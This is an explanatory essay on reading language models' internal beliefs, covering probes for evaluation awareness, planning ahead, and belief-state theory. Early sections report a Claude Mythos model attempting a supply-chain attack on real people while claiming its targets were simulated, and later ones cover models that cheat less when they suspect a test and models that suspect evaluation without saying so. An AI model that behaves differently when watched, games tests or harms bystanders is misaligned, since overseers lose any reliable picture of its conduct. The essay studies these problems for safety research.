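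A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a test misleading only if that suspicion differs between tests and real use and affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of tasks when it is sure they are real and in 1% when it is sure they are tests, with the rate falling linearly as its suspicion rises. If it thinks there is a 90% chance it is being tested during tests and a 20% chance in real use, it will break rules in 1.9% of tests and 8.2% of real tasks. If it put the chance at 50% in both settings, it would break rules 5.5% of the time in both, and the tests would be accurate.

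If researchers could read how strongly a model suspects it is being tested, they could partly correct for the effect on its behaviour. They would measure how behaviour changes with suspicion across many tests, then estimate how the model would behave at the level of suspicion found in real use. This would fail with a model that behaves well whenever it assigns even a 1% chance to being tested, because there might be no tests in which its suspicion falls below that level.

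A model's own words are an unreliable guide to whether it suspects a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated suspicion may have been more an excuse than a belief. The blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports the opposite case, in which a Mythos model behaved as if it had recognised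 a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning.

To detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers would need a reading of its internal state that responds to evidence of a test even when the model never mentions one. The reading should not respond to wording that merely resembles a test when other evidence points to real use. A model may not use the information a probe can decode, so editing the representation being read should also change the model's behaviour as a change of mind about being tested would.

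### Tests and real use as two sources

The theory of belief states suggests that if a model treats tests and real use as two sources of text, reading its suspicion might mean measuring the probability it assigns to the text coming from a test.

Suppose 5% of contexts are tests, so the odds of a test are 1 to 19. Then a phrase appears that is ten times as likely in tests as in real use. The odds become 10 to 19, and the weight on tests rises to about 34%. The table continues the example with a second, equally strong phrase and then a phrase five times as likely in real use as in tests. Its last column assumes that a grade appears later in 30% of tests and 1% of real conversations.

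| Latest evidence | Odds of a test | Weight on tests | Chance that a grade appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 to 19 | 5% | 2% |
| ten times likelier in tests | 10 to 19 | 34% | 11% |
| ten times likelier in tests | 100 to 19 | 84% | 25% |
| five times likelier in real use | 20 to 19 | 51% | 16% |

A classifier trained to separate test prompts from ordinary ones could also produce a score between 0 and 1, but the belief-state account makes predictions that the classifier's success doesn't imply. The weight on being tested should take intermediate values when the evidence is mixed. It should change from token to token, with each piece of evidence multiplying the odds by its own strength. It should also affect what the model predicts will come later, so editing the weight from 5% to 84% should raise the predicted chance of a grade from 2% to 25%.

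If the activations represent the weight linearly, the account also predicts that they will move along a line between "certainly real" and "certainly a test", by 29% of its length after the first phrase and a further 50% after the second. A network that kept a running total of the evidence would instead move by the same amount each time, because the two phrases are equally strong. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring how far the activations move after each phrase.

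The sources could also be personas, or kinds of author, as Simplex suggests. The model's own words would then be further evidence about which persona is writing. Suppose a persona that suspects tests has a weight of 20% before a long reply, and the model samples each word from its own predictions. By the end, that persona's weight will be close to 100% in about 20% of replies and close to zero in the rest. If models work this way, the weight before a reply should match how often the model goes on to express suspicion.

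A reading taken during an obvious test could miss the persona that testers most want to find, one that follows the rules only in tests. During the test, it writes the same text as a persona that always follows the rules, so nothing in the text favours one over the other. If the conversation can't turn into real use later, both personas also imply the same future, and an optimal predictor doesn't need to distinguish them.

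Two sources, "test" and "deployment", are probably too few in any case. The theory's sources exclude each other, and these two don't quite do that. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model trained to reveal its evaluation awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model that a scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, presumably because someone can evaluate a deployed model.

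Models may also distinguish between kinds of test. *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on alignment training by Gravity7, reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave the company's Gemini model scenarios that it recognised as artificial. Recognising them didn't reliably improve its behaviour, and Gemini acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Separate weights on "safety test" and "puzzle" might have predicted this, but a single weight on "test" would not.

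### From questionnaires to probes

The first systematic measurements came from asking models questions. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) contains questions about a model's own nature and circumstances, including some about the difference between testing and deployment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

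A model that can, when asked, tell whether it is being tested might not have considered the question unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies both the ability of models to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so. That propensity was already growing in 2025, when Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gave rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting the awareness reduced such behaviour.

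In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built linear probes from the difference between a model's average activations in testing and deployment contexts. In one pair of examples, the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the answer is yes in one version and no in the other. They built a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six training sets, 480 in all, then used the Situational Awareness Dataset to choose the best layer for each set. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness, as measured by the probes, increased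 with model size according to a power law.

Chaudhary and colleagues averaged each probe's readings over all the tokens in a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does the same. Averaging discards the token-by-token changes that could distinguish a belief from a general impression of the text. If the probability a model assigns to being tested is 5% for the first 90 tokens of a prompt and 84% for the last ten, the average is about 13%, even though the model strongly suspects a test by the end.

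Heidari and colleagues instead read the activation at the last token, where a belief should reflect all the evidence. They built their probes from sixteen pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from an honesty benchmark. In all six open models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. In some layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the probes did worse than chance.

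The models rarely express any suspicion. Another language model judged their replies to 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The probe's reading barely predicted which prompts would produce such signs, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted them at least as well.

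If the probe measured the weight a model gives to being tested, the model should express suspicion more often when the reading is higher. The low correlation is therefore evidence against that interpretation, but only weak evidence. Every prompt came from the same benchmark, so the true weights may have varied little, and so few replies expressed suspicion that there was little to predict. Training may also have taught the models not to mention their suspicions.

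Steering towards the evaluation side of the probe raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction can affect what models write. But the researchers derived it from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it might make a model talk about evaluation without making it suspect that it is being tested. A better experiment would measure behaviour that should depend on this suspicion but doesn't involve mentioning it, such as whether the model takes a forbidden shortcut.

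### Reading the format instead of the belief

The most serious objection to these probes is that they may detect only the format of a test, since benchmark questions often have numbered options and a fixed layout that ordinary conversations lack. Devbunova varied the format and purpose of prompts separately and tested two probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and the second was trained on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

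| Kind of prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

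The probe could still be reading a belief, because an ideal predictor would make nearly the same errors. The labels record where each prompt came from, which the prompt itself may not reveal. Most text laid out as a multiple-choice question does come from tests, and the opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence either way. A belief would differ from a format detector when a prompt's format conflicts with other evidence. Suppose a parent pastes in a multiple-choice question and explains which part of the homework their child doesn't understand. A belief that this is a test should then fall, but a format detector's output should not.

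The probe trained on all four kinds may not have learned the underlying concept, though Devbunova concludes that it did. It was evaluated on prompts from the same four collections it was trained on, so it could have learned the usual topics of requests in one collection of user conversations. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The two studies used different models and data, but such opposite results would be surprising if both kinds of probe detected a model's suspicion.

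*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* suggests that larger models depend less on format. If so, the format problem may be less severe in frontier models than in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering remains difficult, though. In the model trained to reveal its awareness with a marker, adding vectors to the activations worked less well than telling the model whether it was in a test, so the vectors seem to capture only part of what the model uses.

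### How much the newest models suspect

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it. It could raise the possibility of a test in every run, but put the probability at 5% in one run and 95% in another. The 96% figure doesn't distinguish these cases, so a graded reading would add information.

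Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes at length, describes an investigator that uses interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

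The 43% leaves out cases in which the model suspected a test but the suspicion had no visible effect, so the model may have suspected tests more often than that. Every audit is also a test, so we would need the same measurement for real conversations to know whether the audits give a misleading picture. The LessWrong user cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

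Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic had already found cases where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, while auditing the model before its release. These sentences sometimes contain false details, but the researchers corroborated the findings with other methods. The sentences can show that a model suspects it is being tested, but they don't give a probability that researchers could compare with the evidence in the text.

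A small experiment suggests how much the missing probability matters. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%.

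Suppose the line made Fable 5.2 certain that it was being tested, and that its cheating rate changes linearly with its suspicion. If it had no suspicion without the line, its cheating rate in real use would be 34%. If it already thought a test was 50% likely, the 34% would be the average of 7%, its rate when certain of a test, and 61%, its rate in real use. The same test result is therefore compatible with very different behaviour in deployment, and measuring the model's suspicion could help show which to expect.

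The experiment's result has other explanations. For example, the added line about the benchmark measuring behaviour might simply hint to the model that shortcuts count against it. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and describes it as very tentative.

### Where a text comes from and what situation the model is in

Even a probe that correctly reads how likely a model thinks it is that a text comes from a test might not show that the model suspects it is being tested. A student who pastes an exam question into a chat window is using text from a test, but nobody is testing the model. The reverse happens when a tester imitates a worried user, because the model is then being tested with text that looks like an ordinary request. A model could therefore track the origin of text perfectly without ever considering whether it is being tested itself.

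Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They examined the Olmo models at several stages of training. Probes could already separate tests from real conversations in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. The separation improved when developers trained the models on example answers, and the probe's direction hardly changed in later training. Recognising benchmark questions helps a model predict internet text, whether or not it represents itself as the one answering them. Further training may connect that knowledge to the model's own situation, but we can't tell from the probe's direction alone.

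As with the diamond and the viewer's opinion of it, what the model expects to happen next can distinguish the two. If it thinks it is being tested, it should expect someone to grade its answer, but if it thinks only that the text came from a test, it might expect the student to ask for an explanation. Researchers could edit the reading and see which expectation changes, and whether the model becomes more careful about its own actions.

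If a test imitates real use perfectly, including everything that happens afterwards, the model has no evidence to tell the two apart, so it is as suspicious as it would be in real use. That suspicion could still be high. Developers increasingly train models to act in artificial environments, and a model that had learned how common these are might suspect an artificial setting almost everywhere. This would not distort a comparison between the test and real use as long as the model were equally suspicious in both.

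None of these studies calculated how strongly an ideal observer should suspect a test and then looked for that quantity in the model's activations. A researcher could do this by training one small language model on transcripts of tests and another on real conversations. For each token of a new text, the ratio between the two models' probabilities would measure the evidence for a test. Multiplying any chosen starting odds by these ratios would give the correct odds at each token. The researcher could then check whether a larger model's activations follow those odds, especially in texts where the evidence is mixed.

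The larger model might start from different odds or consider a different set of possible sources, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret. A match would be the first direct evidence that a language model holds a graded belief about whether a text comes from a test. Researchers would still need cases like the student's exam question to find out whether the model applies that belief to itself.

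## Can it show what a model expects to happen later?

A belief state fixes the probability of every possible continuation, so a correct reading of one would show what a model expects many tokens ahead, though how much it would show depends on the process. After two As in a row, an ideal observer of Mess3, the slowly changing three-state process, is 97% sure that the generator is in the A state. The chance that it will be there ten steps later is 46%, and after twenty steps it is 36%, barely above the one in three it would be without any observations. A probe that can't predict distant tokens may therefore still be reading the belief state correctly, because in some processes the current state has little effect on distant tokens.

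Some features of a text can be predicted much further ahead than others. A reader of a detective story may have a good idea who will be arrested, but can't guess the exact word forty tokens ahead. Most experiments on language models have tried to decode exact tokens, which are the feature that becomes unpredictable fastest.

### Reading the next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to answer this question, using the model GPT-J-6B. The model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied a single activation from the word "in" into the model's run on an unrelated prompt. If that run also produced "New York City", the activation must have carried information about those words.

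Pal and colleagues tested whether an activation copied from GPT-J into another prompt could be used to predict later tokens. This worked best with a prompt trained for the purpose, which recovered the token after the next one just over 48% of the time. A linear map from a middle layer managed about 25%, and a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs managed 20.1%. The trained prompt probably did better because it used GPT-J's own weights, which already link "New" to "York", so some of the 48% may come from the weights and not from the copied activation. The study covered at most four tokens ahead, and only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

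The signal fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on general text in three larger models. For tokens eight positions ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. How far ahead researchers can read also depends on the task, as the theory suggests. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through graphs also held a good deal of information about later steps.

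### Preparation or by-product

An activation can contain information about later tokens for two reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones.

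To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error on a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, which can train the model to compute information before it is needed. They blocked this signal, so that each position was trained only to predict its own next token. The resulting model, which they call myopic, can still use information from earlier positions, but it was never trained to compute that information for later use.

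The first test used artificial data in which some answers depended on a hard calculation for each of the ten previous inputs. An ordinary transformer did each calculation when the input arrived and stored the result, while the myopic transformer did little better than always answering zero. On natural text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't look back at all reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of looking back, even though it did not prepare for later text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

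*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, a more recent model. The features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to a linear prediction of later tokens than the features that directly helped predict the next token.

Why a model holds information about the future affects how much of that future can be read from it. If the information is a by-product of predicting the next token, it covers only the parts of the future that also matter for that token. A full belief state covers the rest too. Small transformers formed one on random-random-XOR, but so far there is little sign of one in models trained on ordinary text.

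### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry is a good place to look for preparation, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described on the company's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing that line.

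The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features. This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, and the line ended with "habit" instead. Suppressing both words and injecting a feature for "green" affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time, usually after a phrase that fit the word. For instance, a poem about rain continued "And all the world is wet and green".

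This is strong evidence that the model can write towards a word represented in advance. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does so unaided, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but such a model has nothing to plan. They count a model as planning only if it has a representation that causes the later word and shapes the words before it. Some Qwen-3 models met this standard on an easy task. When the 14-billion-parameter version was asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" were active and helped it choose "an" over "a". The smallest versions always chose "a".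 In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme in the larger versions. However, the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old line did.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at a single token, then gave the unsteered model only the second line without its last word and let it fill in the ending. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for lines written without steering, so the wording of the line must have led towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering their models while testing whether the new line helped, which could have hidden a modest effect of the wording. Small models probably write towards a rhyme to some extent, but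 they rarely seem to plan a whole line around one.

Researchers have also decoded coarser properties of a response. *LARFT* (2026) reports that probes could predict the length of a response from the activation at its first token, and treats this as a sign that the model has already settled on a length. If the prompt specifies a length, though, the probe might only be detecting that instruction.

### Forecasts and choices

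Suppose a company uses a model to answer a customer who is threatening to cancel a contract. Someone monitoring the model might want to know whether it expects the company's prices to rise, how it expects the customer to reply, or whether it expects to offer a refund. These are expectations about the world, another person and the model's own behaviour.

For a model trained only to predict text, all expectations about what happens later are forecasts of the same kind. It produces its own reply by sampling from its forecast of what an employee would write.

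That changes when developers train the model to act, for instance by rewarding it whenever a customer stays. Suppose the customer has a 90% chance of staying after a refund and a 30% chance without one. If the model offers a refund 20% of the time, as employees do, the customer stays in 42% of conversations. If training raises the refund rate to 95%, the customer stays in 87%. The model's belief about the customer needn't have changed, but its probability of offering a refund is now a rule for acting, shaped by reward, and no longer describes what employees do.

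The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the responses a model receives, given what it has done, and the probabilities of its own actions. When a model acts, its belief state determines only the probabilities of the responses. A model rewarded for keeping customers and one rewarded for losing them could hold identical beliefs about the same customer and do opposite things. To predict what a model will do, a researcher also has to find out how it chooses its actions.

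Running a model many times from the same point and counting what it does is a simpler way to predict its own behaviour than reading its activations. Reading activations would be most useful when a trial run is expensive or dangerous, when nobody can simulate the responses realistically, or when the model wouldn't write down what it expects.

Training models to act might also make them plan more often. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output and has to continue from its own mistakes, which they suggest creates more pressure to plan. This is a hypothesis, but Maar and colleagues found more signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in the original versions.

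A plan may also involve options the model considers and rejects. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode the path a model had not taken in small artificial worlds described in text. The probe got both members of a matched pair right in 2% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A better-controlled test gave 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion stresses that these failures don't show that the rejected paths are absent from the activations. Even a success would not have shown that the model had worked through the alternative or used it in choosing.

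### Looking back instead of looking ahead

A transformer can behave as if it had a plan without storing one. When it reaches the end of the second line of a couplet, it can attend to the first line and pick a rhyme at that point.

In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word far better than probes at the next few tokens. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines took the new rhyme, and nearly all of this effect depended on five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word before the line break to the line break itself. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at the earlier rhyme word did change the rhyme in the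 larger models, so they were still using information from that word.

A monitor that read Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the line break would often predict the rhyme correctly. But the model would not rely on what the monitor read there, so removing it would not stop the rhyme. This matters more than the accuracy of the prediction to someone who wants to find and delete a harmful plan.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that a model can predict every next token perfectly even when the vector it feeds to its output is not a belief state. Training the model to predict several later tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either. Suppose one context is always followed by 00 or 11, and another is always followed by 01 or 10, with even odds in both cases. Each later bit, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both contexts, so a model could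 get all the separate predictions right with the same vector for both.

### Forcing a compact state

Hu and colleagues designed the Belief State Transformer so that it can't merge such contexts. One encoder reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and another reads the end backwards, and each produces one vector. The model must predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end from these two vectors alone. In the example, if the end is a 1, the bit before it is a 1 in the first context and a 0 in the second, so the forward vector must differ between the two contexts.

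The proof that this gives a full belief state extends the same idea. Starting from the forward vector and an empty ending, the model can predict the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the present. If all these predictions are correct, the forward vector must contain everything needed to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities.

"The Belief State Transformer" tested its model on star graphs, where several paths lead out from a central node. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections and must write the path from the centre to a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because each node after that has one way forward. Models with ordinary training learn to follow paths but pick the first step at random, so they succeed at most half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of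 graph tested. Small networks trained on its first vector could predict every later step of the path, whereas the ordinary model's vector held only part of this information.

It also did better at filling in the middle of simple children's stories. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated its version better than that of a similarly sized standard model 64% of the time. But the original design trained about fifteen times more slowly than an ordinary transformer and was worse at predicting the next token. A later version predicted as well as the ordinary transformer but was about four times slower. All these models were small, and Hu and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

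*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. A small extra network is trained to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. This adds the recursive property that, together with perfect next-token prediction, makes the vector a belief state. The method improved results on tests of reasoning, planning and language modelling. The extra network can also draft several tokens for the main model to check at once, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

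The speed gives developers a reason to adopt such methods that is unrelated to safety. If developers adopted them, researchers would know which vector to examine for a model's expectations, instead of searching every layer and position. They would still have to decode the vector, because neither training method requires its information to be readable by a linear probe.

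## Why do sceptics doubt that the results will matter for frontier systems?

The best evidence for belief states comes from small networks trained on data from generators that researchers wrote. Nobody knows the generator of human text, and no computer could do exact inference over it. Developers also give frontier systems further training for purposes other than prediction. Simplex has raised some of these problems. Other doubts come from researchers who study how networks take shortcuts, and from interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that now prefer work that can be put to use sooner.

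### Many generators fit the same text

Without a known generator, researchers have no correct beliefs to fit a probe to. More data wouldn't solve this, because different generators can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities.

Two generators of fair coin tosses illustrate the problem. One has a single state and emits heads or tails with equal probability. The other has two states, "the last toss was heads" and "the last toss was tails". It also emits heads or tails with equal probability, then moves to the state that matches the toss. An observer's belief about the first generator's state never changes, while each toss makes the observer certain of the second generator's state. A linear probe could recover the second belief perfectly from any network that passes along the latest token, even an untrained one.

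In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Belief-state researchers often use untrained networks as a comparison, but they have seldom tested one generator against another.

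The best reply is that all optimal predictors must make the same distinctions, even though different generators can produce the same data. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved this for causal states, and their result rules out the second coin generator, whose two states imply the same future. Researchers could also treat the language model itself as the generator. With access to the model, they can calculate the probability it gives to any continuation, and so check whether it predicts the same future after two different contexts. This would reveal what the model expects, which is mostly what a monitor needs, even though those expectations may be wrong. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens, so researchers would have to rely on samples.

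The reply leaves open what the distinctions mean. Two contexts might have different futures because one author is lying or because one text is fiction, and either explanation might fit the same predictions. Someone looking for deception needs to know which is right. Also, the uniqueness result applies only to optimal predictors. Suppose the predictions of two generators differ by 0.001 nats per token on average, and a model does 0.01 nats worse than either. We then can't tell from the model's loss which generator it approximates.

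### No model can do the ideal inference

Even if someone wrote down the generator of human text, a model could not compute the correct beliefs about it. That generator surely has far more than twenty parts, but even twenty parts with three states each have about 3.5 billion combined states. If every combination can lead to every other, one exact update takes about 12 billion billion multiplications. A trillion-parameter model that uses each parameter once per token does about a trillion multiplications, or 12 million times fewer.

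The ideal observer can be a poor guide to what a model believes. For example, a text might give an enormous number and then list its prime factors. An observer with unlimited computing power is certain of the factors before reading them, because the number determines them, but a language model may be unable to predict them. Someone who trained a probe to match the ideal observer would then be looking for a belief that the model doesn't have.

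Simplex replies that networks approximate in structured ways. If the twenty parts are independent, updating them separately takes only 180 multiplications. *Transformers learn factored representations* adds that this shortcut is stable when the parts are conditionally independent. If an observer's beliefs about the parts start out slightly correlated, that small error fades as tokens arrive and the beliefs drift towards being uncorrelated.

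Many beliefs about text are correlated for good reason, though. A reader of a detective story may be sure that exactly one of two suspects is guilty, which separate beliefs about each suspect can't express. A network with limited space can keep only some correlations, and the theory can't yet predict which. Researchers have described approximations that networks might use, such as adding up the evidence from separate tokens or using only the last few tokens, but each fits some processes and fails on others.

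Rare situations are the most worrying for safety. If a situation comes up once in 100,000 tokens and the model's prediction there is 5 nats worse than it could be, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats, so training does little to correct the error. A model can be close to optimal on average and still have badly wrong beliefs about an unusual theft or an unfamiliar kind of test.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

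A network might also predict well with many narrow rules instead of tracking the situation behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such rules by studying how trained networks learn something new. If a network has organised its knowledge around the true state of a system, it should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on that state. Unlike a linear probe, their method, called an inductive bias probe, doesn't read activations.

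They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. For orbits in our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

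In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula that would summarise the network's force predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

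Belief-state theory can explain part of this failure. A planet's mass has little effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so tracking the mass would do little to help a network predict positions, even though the force depends on it. But the theory can't easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network can calculate directly from the positions in its input.

Two simpler systems allow a closer comparison with belief states. In the first, called a lattice, a marker starts at one end of a row of up to five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put at each step. The second is the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board. In both, the network receives only the moves, and an ideal observer always knows the state for certain.

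Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each state in a lattice with five positions, trained the network further on a few examples and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with many random assignments. One score measures whether two sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer, and the other measures whether sequences that lead to different states get different answers. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

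| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict the lattice helped the LSTM on both scores, but learning to predict Othello moves helped the transformer on neither, although the trained networks' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. The networks tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

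This seems to contradict the central prediction of belief-state theory, that a good predictor distinguishes states with the same next token but different later ones. In the five-position lattice, all three moves are legal from both the second and fourth positions. But after a move to the left, a marker that started in the second position is at the end of the row and can't move left again, while one that started in the fourth still can. A predictor that merged the two positions would soon make mistakes, yet the trained networks place every move correctly.

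The two findings are compatible if the distinction exists in the network but has little influence on what it learns next. Shai and colleagues found that a transformer can drop such distinctions in its last layer while keeping them in earlier ones. If further training builds mostly on the last layer, the network will group states by their legal next moves even though its earlier layers track the full state. Vafa and colleagues didn't look inside the network, so they can't rule this out. They did show that a network can predict almost perfectly and still not use the underlying state in a new task, which is a problem for predicting what a frontier model will do after further training.

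### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that good performance can hide disorganised internal representations. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. A researcher can also draw each neuron's activity as a separate picture.

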